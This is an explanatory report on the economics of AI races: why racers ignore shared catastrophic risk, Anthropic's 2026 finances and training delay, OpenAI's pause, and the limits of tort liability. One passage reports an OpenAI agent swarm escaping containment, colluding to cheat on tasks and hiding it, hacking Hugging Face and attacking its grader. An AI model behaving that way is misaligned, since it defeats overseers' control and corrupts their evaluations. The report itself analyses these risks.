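# Private costs of losing an AI race and shared costs of unsafe racing

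## Who pays for losing an AI race, and who pays for an accident?

An AI race is a contest in which companies or states ("racers") each try to build more capable artificial intelligence before the others do. The leading companies include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and most writing about races between states concerns the United States and China. A racer can gain speed by giving up safety, for example by testing a new model for fewer weeks or by moving computer chips from safety research to training the next model. The worry is that enough of this leads to a catastrophic accident, or to a catastrophic loss of human control over an AI system, that harms many people beyond the racer that caused it.

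The private cost of losing an AI race is what a racer, or the person leading it, loses when a rival gets ahead. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of research on general-purpose AI, a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors, and governments may face a similar trade-off when they think other countries are not taking comparable measures. In a catastrophe, most of the victims would be people who never entered the race. A racer choosing between caution and speed therefore weighs its own loss against one that falls mainly on strangers, and the simplest version of the argument is that the racer will choose too much speed. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, applies the same reasoning to states, since the whole world shares the risk of extinction but only the winner gets supremacy.

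### Externalities and hazards

In economics, an externality is a cost of someone's choice that falls on other people, so the person choosing doesn't take it into account. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling, 2010), a primer from the International Monetary Fund, gives the example of a factory owner who weighs production costs against revenue but leaves out the neighbours' medical bills and the tourists who stop coming because of the pollution. Because the owner's costs are lower than society's, the factory produces too much. The definition in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also requires that the victims get no compensation. An owner who has to pay for the harm internalises it, as economists put it, and so has a reason to reduce it. In 1920 the British economist Arthur Pigou proposed making owners pay through a tax equal to the harm.

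AI already produces externalities of the ordinary sort. When someone uses an AI system to make intimate images of a person without consent, the victim bears costs that appear nowhere in the developer's accounts. A catastrophe is harder to price because it has not happened. What a racer imposes on others today is a higher chance of one, and the usual way to describe that chance is a hazard. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, defines it as the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs, given that none has occurred yet. A hazard of 1 percent a month adds up to 12 percent over a year, and the probability of a catastrophe in that year is about 11 percent. (It is slightly less than 12 because each month's risk counts only if the earlier months have passed safely.)

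Gan's model assumes that knowledge about safety builds up over time, so a faster lab reaches each level of capability knowing less, which raises the total danger. If that assumption fails and nobody learns anything about safety in the extra months, slowing down increases the danger, because a slower lab also keeps each dangerous AI model in use for longer.

When speeding up does add danger, the hazard externality is the part of the added risk that a lab ignores because it falls on others. If three labs have equal stakes and a catastrophe at any one of them would destroy all three stakes, a lab deciding whether to speed up counts its own third of the loss and ignores the other two thirds. Gan's comparison includes only the labs' losses. Adding losses to customers and bystanders would make the ignored share far larger.

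### Transfers, divided harms and ruin

The harm from an AI accident can be "shared" in two quite different senses, and neither resembles what a company bears when it loses the race.

A lab's loss from losing a race is mostly a transfer to its rivals. The prize is the profit or power that goes to whoever leads, and rivals can take it from one another. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) lists profits, market share and economic power as possible prizes. In Gan's calibration, three evenly matched labs each have a one-in-three chance of winning. If one gets a year ahead, its chance rises to about 55 percent and each rival's falls to about 22 percent. The two labs that fell behind are worse off, but the changes across all three labs add up to zero.

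A divided harm is a fixed total spread over many people, so each person's share shrinks as more people share it. Suppose an AI product causes $1 billion of damage, spread evenly across a hundred million internet users. Each loses $10, which is too little for anyone to sue over. If the company is one of those users, it also loses $10 and will hardly notice. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives the example of falling trust in online sources, a harm so diffuse that it may be difficult to hold any single company liable.

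Ruin works differently, because each party suffers it in full no matter how many others do too. Economists call clean air nonrival, meaning that one person breathing it leaves no less for others. A global catastrophe is also nonrival, but it is a harm rather than a benefit. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, writes D for the harm ruin does to one racer. With two racers the combined harm is 2D, but each counts only D, even if it is honest with itself about the danger. Each additional victim raises the total without changing the harm to the racer itself. Ruin in this sense doesn't have to mean extinction. Bova and colleagues mention a disaster that leads to a complete ban on the technology, which would hit every AI firm alike.

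### An invented example

In a hypothetical race, five AI firms, each worth $1 trillion, compete for a $1 trillion prize. If one firm cuts its safety work, its chance of winning rises by 10 percentage points, taken equally from its four rivals. That gain is worth $100 billion to the firm. The cut also adds 1 percentage point to the chance of a disaster that would wipe out all five firms and cost $50 trillion in all. The expected loss to society is $500 billion, but the firm that made the cut has an expected loss of only $10 billion, because it can lose at most its own $1 trillion.

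| Expected change, in billions of dollars | Firm that cuts safety | Four other firms | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prize | +100 | −100 | 0 | 0 |
| Disaster | −10 | −40 | −450 | −500 |
| Sum | +90 | −140 | −450 | −500 |

The firm cuts safety even though it has considered the disaster and correctly valued the loss from its own destruction. The cut would stop being profitable only if it added 10 percentage points to the risk instead of 1, and the expected loss to the world would then be $5 trillion.

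A catastrophe could cost far more than $50 trillion. US regulators generally value a life at $10 million, as Gilson (2026) reports in an article on the Stanford economist Charles Jones, so five million deaths alone would cost $50 trillion. A disaster that killed a large part of humanity would widen the gap between the firm's $10 billion and everyone's loss by orders of magnitude.

If all five firms make the same cut, their chances of winning the prize return to where they started, but the risk of disaster rises by about 5 percentage points. That increase costs each firm an expected $50 billion and people outside the industry more than $2 trillion. Every firm would have been better off if none had cut, yet each still gains $90 billion from its own cut whatever the others do. Jones calls the AI race a classic prisoner's dilemma for this reason. Whether the label fits depends on the numbers.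 *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, argues that joint restraint becomes stable once ruin is likely enough or bad enough.

The prize row in the table sums to zero because some lab wins the prize whether or not labs cut safety. If the $100 billion were a gain to society, the case against cutting safety would be weaker by that amount. Gan imagines a speed limit that binds every lab. Under it, all the labs finish later, each has the same chance of winning as before, and the prize no longer gives any of them a reason to hurry.

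The zero is only approximately right. If AI brings better medicine, patients benefit from getting it a year sooner, and that benefit belongs in the total. It can also matter who wins. Suppose the firm in the example builds systems that are 5 points less likely to cause the disaster than its rivals' systems. Then its extra 10 points of winning chance lower the overall risk by half a point. That is worth $250 billion to the world, or half the damage done by the cut. Tan calls this kind of motive for racing a "saviour premium" and attributes versions of it to the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. They may be sincere, but they cannot all be right that their own company is the safest.

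### How far the comparison with pollution goes

*Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, an essay by an economist who wrote a free-market textbook, compares AI risk to a series of pollution problems, each harder to solve than the last. A noisy bakery can settle with its neighbours, perhaps by giving them free bread. If the bakery fouls the air of a whole city, there are too many neighbours to bargain with, but a city or national government can step in. Global pollution is harder to control because it requires agreement among governments. AI risk poses the same problem, and people also disagree about whether the "pollution" is harmful at all and when its effects would arrive.

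In theory, bargaining would solve the invented example. The firm gains $90 billion from its cut and everybody else loses $590 billion, so if the losers paid the firm $100 billion to keep its safety work, everyone would be better off. The economist Ronald Coase first discussed solutions of this kind in 1960, and according to Helbling they require clear property rights, low negotiating costs and no hidden information. An AI race mostly lacks these conditions. The victims number in the billions, nobody has a recognised right to a given level of safety, and outsiders can't easily check whether a firm that took the money kept its promise.

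So far AI looks like a hard case of pollution, but it differs in kind because an AI racer would be among the victims of a catastrophe it caused, while a factory owner can live upwind. Askell and colleagues point out in a footnote that a company will not treat a safety failure as an externality if the failure also harms the company or its customers, though it may still give that failure too little weight. In the example, the entry of minus $10 billion gives the racer a real reason for caution, but one that is much too small.

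Whether that reason affects a racer's behavior depends on what the racer thinks would happen if it slowed down. If a rival would cause the catastrophe anyway, slowing down would not prevent it. Wioletta Dziuda, who co-wrote *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), described the firms' reasoning to UChicago News: since a disaster would reach them whether or not they were in the market, "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

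### Two claims, and where they come from

The argument goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It models several teams that can each improve their odds of building the first AI by taking fewer precautions. A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and somewhere in between if a rival succeeds. Disaster is therefore equally bad for every team, and the model leaves out everyone outside the race. In 2019, Askell and colleagues, then at OpenAI, added these outsiders, treating harm to third parties as a negative externality and the race to the bottom on safety as a collective action problem.

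This work has led to two separate claims. One is that racers bear too little of the risk they create and therefore go faster than they would if they bore all of it. The invented example shows that this can happen, but every quantity that matters in it is assumed, starting with how much a company loses when a rival overtakes it. It also assumes that the firm's only loss from an accident would be its own ruin. To make the cut unprofitable, the firm would have to bear $10 trillion of the $50 trillion. That is ten times what the firm is worth, so no court could collect it.

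The other claim is that leaders may expect heavier punishment for losing a race than for contributing to a shared disaster, which is called blame asymmetry. A chief executive or president whose side falls behind answers for it personally, but if five racers contribute to a disaster, each leader can blame the other four. The leader decides how fast to go, and may fear something other than what would hurt the company or country. Where blame asymmetry exists, it could therefore push a racer to go faster than would serve even its own narrow interest. For instance, a large state would bear a large share of the harm from any global catastrophe through the deaths of its own citizens, so it has much more reason for caution than the firm in the example, but its president may still be more afraid of being blamed for losing to a rival.

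## What does an AI company lose by being overtaken, and does it act on that fear?

In the invented example, a firm that lost the race missed the prize but kept its $1 trillion business. A real AI company may be much worse off in second place, because it has borrowed against future growth and its customers can move to whoever has the better model. Most of the evidence on how much it would lose comes from Anthropic, which had to disclose its finances before selling shares to the public in November 2026.

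### What Anthropic has at stake

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion before its listing, above OpenAI's last reported valuation, according to City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up*. The listing on November 19 raised $81 billion, the largest initial public offering on record, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The Associated Press reported that the company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion by the end of that day.

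Most of that value depends on sales that Anthropic hasn't made yet. Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026), a Chinese summary of the company's prospectus, gives revenue of $41 million for 2023, $4.6 billion for 2025 and $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives $17.0 billion for the third quarter alone. At that rate Anthropic takes in $68 billion a year, and investors were paying about 26 times that for the company. Investors would be unlikely to pay that much if they expected a rival to take its customers.

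Anthropic has also promised to spend on a scale that only fast growth could support. Its amended filing lists $895.4 billion of commitments for compute, meaning the chips and data centres that train and run AI models. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. The bills fall due over many years, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's cash before the listing at $131 billion. One bad quarter therefore wouldn't ruin the company, but a few bad years might, because it would still owe its suppliers. One of the largest suppliers, Google, is also a rival.

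Other companies have made similar bets. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, Mills (2026) cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over the next five years. She writes that the leading labs will have to outpace their competitors to earn a profit on that money.

Anthropic could lose revenue quickly if it fell behind. According to Huxiu, about 83 percent of its 2025 revenue came from customers who pay for what they use, and they can cut their spending without waiting for a contract to end. So far they have mostly increased it. Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900 percent, which means existing customers spend roughly nine times what they spent a year earlier.

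Analysts disagree about whether customers would stay loyal if a competitor offered a better product. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an investment research note, estimates that a lead on benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) has a half-life of six to twelve months, but its analysts think customers would stay longer than the lead lasts. Businesses have built Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into the systems that test and release their software, and replacing the underlying model doesn't undo that work. If the analysts are right, a company that falls behind for a few months would lose some new business but keep most of its existing business.

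Shareholders can't easily force Anthropic to hurry. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing that US law requires before a listing, Anthropic describes itself as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against those of the people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI. The seven founders together hold 50.1 percent of the vote on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake will choose most of the board. Investors who disagree can still sell their shares or refuse to put in more money, which is a serious threat to a company with $895 billion of compute to pay for.

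As Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's S-1, a filing for investors, the core of the company's business plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, which means using AI models to build more capable successors. The company says it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the same filing warns of catastrophic or existential risks to humanity. Anthropic thus considers recursive self-improvement necessary for its survival as a business, while many safety researchers consider it especially dangerous.

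### Companies that fell behind

Anthropic slipped in the third quarter of 2026. According to Mowshowitz, people disliked several of its models, while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 144 percent between the first quarter and the second, but by only 47 percent between the second and the third. Revenue still rose by more than $5 billion in those three months, and Mowshowitz mentions other possible causes of the slowdown, including a seasonal dip and trouble over data retention. Anthropic also went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million, but Rijo attributes this to $5 billion of short-term compute, so the loss is weak evidence that customers left.

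Google looked like a loser much earlier. In February 2023, Reuters reported that its parent company, Alphabet, had lost about $100 billion of market value in a day after the chatbot Bard made a mistake in an advertisement. By September 2026, Google was among the top four AI companies, according to Martin in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an interview published by the Council on Foreign Relations. Google could pay for its recovery out of an enormous advertising business, which Anthropic and OpenAI don't have. But Anthropic also came from behind. Former OpenAI researchers founded it in 2021, and five years later investors valued it more highly than OpenAI.

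These cases suggest that being overtaken for a few months is expensive but survivable. They probably make it look safer than it is, because all of these companies recovered, and companies that dropped out of the race get less attention. Also, none of them fell behind a rival that had AI doing most of its research. If recursive self-improvement works as Anthropic assumes in its business plan, a lead might grow instead of shrinking, and these cases would be a poor guide to the future.

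Companies can quickly lose customers to rivals for reasons unrelated to their speed in the AI race. In February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to let the US government use them for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Graylin (2026), a technology executive who now works on the economics of AI at Stanford, says in *The AGI Windfall Mirage* that defence work moved to OpenAI, and that paying subscribers then left OpenAI for Anthropic in protest at OpenAI's Pentagon deal.

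Racing can also drive staff away, as it did in the best-documented departures of 2026. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September because he thought his employer and OpenAI were both gambling with people's lives. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says many recruits joined because of some responsible practice the company was known for. A company that drops its safety work to keep up may therefore find it harder to hire the people it needs. The 2026 departures don't settle whether researchers also leave a lab when its models fall behind.

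### Is the prize a mirage?

Graylin thinks AI companies are racing for a prize that doesn't exist. He writes that many heads of AI labs believe the first company to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that can do any intellectual work a person can) will collect close to the world's whole white-collar wage bill, about $30 trillion a year. SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, told investors in writing that its potential market was $28.5 trillion, and *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) cites a figure of $30 trillion for Anthropic.

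His main argument is that competition would pass the gains on to somebody else. If AI makes a task ten times cheaper and several companies sell similar AI, the price of the task falls, benefiting first the businesses that use AI and then their customers. Cheap models that anyone can download, many of them Chinese, push prices down further. Graylin and two co-authors studied 51 successful business deployments of AI and found that results varied hugely with the same technology. The organisation using the AI made the difference, never the model, which makes it harder to charge a high price for having the best model.

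He compares the AI labs with Cisco, which sold the equipment that ran the early internet. In March 2000 Cisco was the most valuable company in the world, at about $555 billion. Its shares then lost around 86 percent of their value in two years and did not regain their peak until December 2025. Cisco's predictions about the internet were correct and its revenue kept growing, but investors had paid for larger profits than it went on to make.

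If Graylin is right, an AI company gives up less by slowing down than its leaders suppose. This may not calm the race, for two reasons. First, companies act on the prize they expect, and their leaders and investors have staked trillions on a large one. Second, a company can fear losing even if winning brings no windfall. Graylin says AI companies have "no moat and no loyalty", and such a company has to keep racing just to keep its customers. A business with heavy debts and thin margins may fear a six-month lag more than a comfortable monopolist would. So on Graylin's account, the reward for winning is smaller, but the penalty for losing is about the same and may even be larger.

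In June 2026, when Anthropic's sales were running at $44 billion a year, he wrote that demand would soon cool. By the third quarter, sales were running at $68 billion a year. He may still be right, since Cisco also grew fast before it crashed, but so far the market has rewarded the companies that kept up.

### From dropped promises to an escaped swarm

A company that fears being overtaken will hesitate to promise to stop unilaterally. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew such a promise from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need. Earlier versions had committed the company to pause if it could not make a more capable model safe enough. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead.

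OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had really changed, publicly admit the change to its requirements, check that this did not add much to the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards more protective than its rival's.

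There is a reasonable argument for such a clause. If a careless company already offers a dangerous capability, a careful company that withholds it does little for public safety and loses customers. But the clause also ties every company's safeguards to those of the least careful one. If several companies have such clauses, one reckless release allows all of them to lower their standards a little. In OpenAI's version, OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the conditions.

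Then, in the summer of 2026, an accident frightened the industry. A swarm of agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, broke out of the contained environment in which OpenAI was running them. According to Martin, they organised themselves to cheat on their assigned tasks and concealed this. They hacked Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) adds that some agents sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and that the swarm tried to break into the system grading its work.

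Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but OpenAI paused parts of its work on new models, according to *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026). Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that behaved just as badly could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The company whose agents escaped would have paid very little of that.

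That summer 1,224 employees of the leading labs signed a letter about the need to be able to slow down, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, calls it the most important open letter in years. In early September, three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and described it as a generational leap, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved safety well enough to go on "scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

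### What Amodei would do alone

In an essay published on September 12, Amodei argued for pacing, which means slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. He made clear that this does not mean halting training. Anthropic committed to only one of the three steps in his plan.

That step was to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check whether a company follows its own safety practices and can report incidents. Outsiders would see trade secrets and might publish embarrassing findings, but their access would slow the company little or not at all. To limit the pace of progress, however, Amodei wanted companies in democratic countries to coordinate, with help from their governments because some forms of coordination would be legally difficult. The last step was an agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as one is possible.

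The September essay therefore fits the simple model of a racer quite well. Anthropic was willing to act alone where it would lose little ground, but it asked for a common rule before taking steps that might lose it a lot. Amodei said a coordinated strategy would give companies time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage. Within a day, the heads of OpenAI, Google's AI business and xAI had agreed with him.

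By the end of November the line had moved:

| Measure | Anthropic's position in September | Anthropic's position at the end of November |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded outside evaluators | Would do it alone | Has begun, and wants a law requiring it of others |
| Limits on the speed of progress | Needed industry coordination and government help | Has delayed one model by at least six weeks and will try a 14-day wait after training; wants a law for anything stricter |
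| Agreement with China | Needed governments | Still needs governments |

### OpenAI's pause and the White House Accord

OpenAI slowed down next, pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 after a research model gained limited internet access, according to its own account in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). It resumed after tightening its controls and now trains its most advanced models without live internet access.

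There is little sign that its rivals gained from the pause. In mid-November OpenAI released a new version of Astra, and Epoch AI, a research group that compares models, found it roughly level with Anthropic's best. But the pause lasted only eleven days, and it stopped training, not sales. A company could make up eleven days before anyone outside noticed, so the episode shows only that a short pause does a company little harm. We can't infer from it how much ground a company would lose by pausing for three or six months.

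OpenAI may have given up more in a different decision. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that safety concerns would delay the company's stock market listing, as Martin mentions. Huxiu describes the listings as a race that Anthropic then led, and Anthropic raised its record $81 billion while OpenAI waited. If raising money early lets a company buy compute that a rival then can't have, this was a real concession. But Altman may have had other reasons to wait, and delaying a listing doesn't slow the training of a company's models.

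*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, of September 29, as encouraging the industry to take steps similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators. The Accord sets no limit on speed, so the companies did not get the common rule they had asked for. Evaluators can tell the public that a company is going too fast, which might shame it into slowing down, but each company still chooses its own pace without knowing what the others will choose.

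In early November METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimated from Anthropic's internal data that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers believed that much of the acceleration came from the help of AI itself. Amodei, who leads Anthropic, had warned about this development in September.

### A six-week delay

On November 18, the day before the listing, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers pointed to the promise the company dropped in February. The statement had more than 1,000 signatures within a week. On the day of the listing, over 100 protesters demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters.

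In his second essay, published on November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by then. The six-week delay applies to pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, although some headlines described a pause in releases, such as *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision.

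Anthropic's six-week training delay was unilateral and went further than many observers expected. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not pace itself on its own. In the essay, quoted in Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead is three months, the delay removes nearly half of it.

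Another way to judge the size of the loss is to use Gan's estimate that a year's lead adds about 22 percentage points to a lab's chance of winning. If the effect is roughly proportional, six weeks add two or three points, or about $25 billion on a prize of $1 trillion. That is a lot of money to give up for safety, but it is less than 2 percent of what Anthropic was worth on the day it listed.

The six-week delay is small compared with what Amodei says the world needs. In September he wrote that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Six weeks is between 6 and 12 percent of that. He also wants companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before they use a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a wait of 14 days, which is about 16 to 23 percent of that. These comparisons are rough, because a trial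 can be extended and a proposal for a law is partly a starting point for negotiation. Still, in both cases Anthropic is doing much less alone than its chief executive wants everyone to do together, as we would expect if it feared being overtaken.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent that day, which added roughly $260 billion to its market value. The rise is only weak evidence that a company can safely hold back on its own. Part of it may have come from industry rumours over the preceding weekend that Anthropic had found a way for AI to defeat encryption, which the company has not confirmed and some experts doubt. Investors may also have read the delay as a sign that the next model would be unusually powerful, or hoped that regulators would treat a careful company more gently. And the stock had been listed only eleven days earlier, so its price was a noisy measure of how investors judged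 the delay.

AI stocks fell in the week after Amodei, Altman and the others called in September for everyone to slow down, and Martin takes this as evidence of the pressure against restraint. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company should lose more by slowing down alone than by slowing down with its rivals, but stock prices appeared to show the opposite. This is probably partly because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had listed shares in September. The companies whose shares fell were others in the industry. Those that sell chips and data centres to every racer would lose business in a general slowdown, while one customer's six-week delay hardly affects them. The September fall therefore shows who would lose from a common rule, but it is weak evidence about what a single lab would lose by slowing down.

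### A trap, an excuse or a moat

Observers disagree about the companies' motives. Martin thinks the dilemma is genuine, because no company wants to slow down without some assurance that the others won't take advantage. This explains why rivals who agree on little else all asked for the same thing, why they acted first on measures that didn't slow them down, and why they didn't simply make a deal among themselves. An agreement between competitors to hold back their products may also be illegal, which is partly why Amodei wants government support. The US government has so far shown no wish to help. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the country could not pause because China would not.

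Others think the companies want to race and use their rivals as an excuse. Coxon said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Alex Bores, a member of the New York state legislature, said that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns, told Mills that lab employees keep asking each other whether they should stop. He thinks they should, whatever their competitors do.

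A company that sincerely wanted a common rule would support one when it had the chance, and Anthropic's record is mixed. It publicly opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and later endorsed SB 53, which Lansing (2026) calls far weaker in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*. In October 2026, a bill that Anthropic had drafted for Congress leaked. It would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, was not sure it was better than no bill. A month later, Amodei argued that a federal law should mainly be a floor, with states free to go further, and that obeying it should not protect companies from lawsuits. Whether he had changed his mind after the criticism or the draft had never said what he wanted, a company looking for an excuse would have avoided this later position.

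The most suspicious reading is that pacing would protect the companies already in front. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, says that the word "frontier" functions like a moat, and Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race when it asked for a slower one. Testing and auditing are a heavier burden for a small company than for one with $131 billion in cash, and a leader that helps write the rules can write them to suit itself. But a speed limit at the frontier holds back the leaders. If Anthropic must wait 90 days before using its newest model in research and a competitor six months behind doesn't have to, the competitor catches up. Rules on testing might well entrench Anthropic, but a strict speed limit would more likely weaken its position unless the limit also applied to the companies behind it.

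Anthropic calls its answer a "Race to the Top". Amodei claims that a successful and careful company leads others to improve, both by publishing its safety methods and through its recruits, who tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them, and those companies then copy it. He says Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead to do what it thought right. He thinks stopping altogether would be infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states must not get there first and because he believes safe AI is possible.

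Amodei also concedes the main difficulty, that a company has more influence when it leads but that leading speeds up everyone else. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race towards superintelligence as well as one towards better safety. Since Amodei admits that a company can run the safety race from behind, it isn't obvious to Mowshowitz why Anthropic needs to be in front. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests, but says that at other times it doesn't.

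The three readings are compatible, and in a company of several thousand people all of them can easily be true. The events of 2026 show that fear of being overtaken doesn't always keep a company from slowing down alone. OpenAI stopped for eleven days and Anthropic for at least six weeks, though both stops were short enough to leave the order of the race much as it was. A harder test may come in January, when Anthropic has to decide whether its safety work has gone well enough to begin training. It would lose more with each further month of delay than with the one before.

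## How much of a disaster's cost could the law put on the company that caused it?

After a large AI disaster, a lawsuit would recover very little of the cost. Tort law, which lets people sue those who injure them, is supposed to make companies pay for the harm they do. If a court could make a company pay for all the harm its AI did, the company would count that harm as its own and the hazard externality would disappear. AI looks like a better fit for tort law than greenhouse gases, which come from millions of sources. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, points out in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* that victims can often trace an AI harm to one system and the company that trained it.

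### Where a lawsuit falls short

Victims would normally have to prove negligence by naming a reasonable precaution that the company didn't take and showing that it would have prevented the injury. Weil expects this to be extremely difficult. Under current US law, not building the AI system doesn't count as a reasonable precaution, so a company that took every known precaution might owe nothing even if it went ahead with a system nobody could control.

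The company could also blame somebody else. If a terrorist used its AI model to design a virus, the company could argue that the terrorist caused the deaths, or that a rival's model would have helped just as much. Investigators might never establish where the virus came from, just as people still disagree about whether Covid-19 escaped from a laboratory.

Even if the victims win, they can usually collect only from the company, because its shareholders have limited liability and lose at most the value of their shares. If the award is larger than the company's assets, the company goes bankrupt and the victims share what is left with its other creditors. Weil writes in Noema that a company in this position has no financial reason to avoid further harm. For example, a company that would go bankrupt after killing one million people would lose no more money by killing ten million.

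If AI systems caused human extinction or took control, no court would be left to hear a lawsuit. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large for compensation to be feasible. If so, companies would have too little reason to be careful even if courts handled every smaller accident perfectly.

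### Why a company that can't pay takes too little care

Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it can't pay all the damages it owes. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) is the standard analysis of how such a company behaves. One of its examples is an electric utility with $200 million that runs a nuclear plant where a serious accident would cause about $1 billion of harm.

Suppose that the chance of an accident is 2 percent a year, and that better training for the operators would cut it to 1 percent at a cost of $5 million. (These numbers are invented.) The training would prevent $10 million of expected harm a year, so it is well worth the cost. But the utility can't lose more than its $200 million, so the training would save it only $2 million in expected losses, and it will not pay $5 million for that.

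In Shavell's model, a company spends *x* on care, and the probability of an accident, *p*(*x*), falls as *x* rises. If an accident does harm *h*, the best level of care for society minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*. Assuming a company cares only about its average profit, one whose assets *y* are smaller than *h* minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*y* instead. It stops spending when another dollar of care would save it less than a dollar, but at that point another dollar would still save society *h*/*y* dollars, which is $5 for the utility. A company with very few assets takes no care.

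The problem also affects whether a company takes up a dangerous activity at all. If nuclear power saves the utility $10 million a year compared with coal, the plant costs society more than it saves, because the expected harm is $20 million a year without the training, or $10 million plus the training's cost if the utility provides it. The utility expects to lose only $4 million, so it builds the plant. An AI company can make the same mistake when it decides whether to train a model, even if it then trains the model carefully.

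Shavell also found that negligence law gives a judgment-proof company more reason for care than strict liability, which makes it pay for any harm it causes, careless or not. Suppose the utility has $300 million. Under strict liability, the training still saves it only $3 million, so it refuses. Under negligence law, it owes nothing after an accident if it trained its operators properly, but has an expected loss of $6 million if it didn't, so it pays for the training. This advantage depends on courts knowing what proper care would have been, which is a problem for AI. Weil favours strict liability precisely because he doubts that plaintiffs could prove this.

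### A leading lab and a $16 trillion disaster

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman 2025) mentions Hurricane Katrina, which did an estimated $125 billion of damage, and Covid-19, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Anthropic had roughly $212 billion in cash after its listing, so it could probably pay for a disaster as costly as Katrina, but it could pay only about 1.3 percent of Covid-19's cost to the United States.

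Its owners would also lose its market value, which was $1.75 trillion on the first day of trading, or about 11 percent of the cost of a $16 trillion disaster. Most of this value would vanish without reaching any victim, but the prospect of losing it should still make the owners more careful. By Shavell's reasoning, a company facing that loss would stop spending on safety when another dollar would still prevent about $9 of harm.

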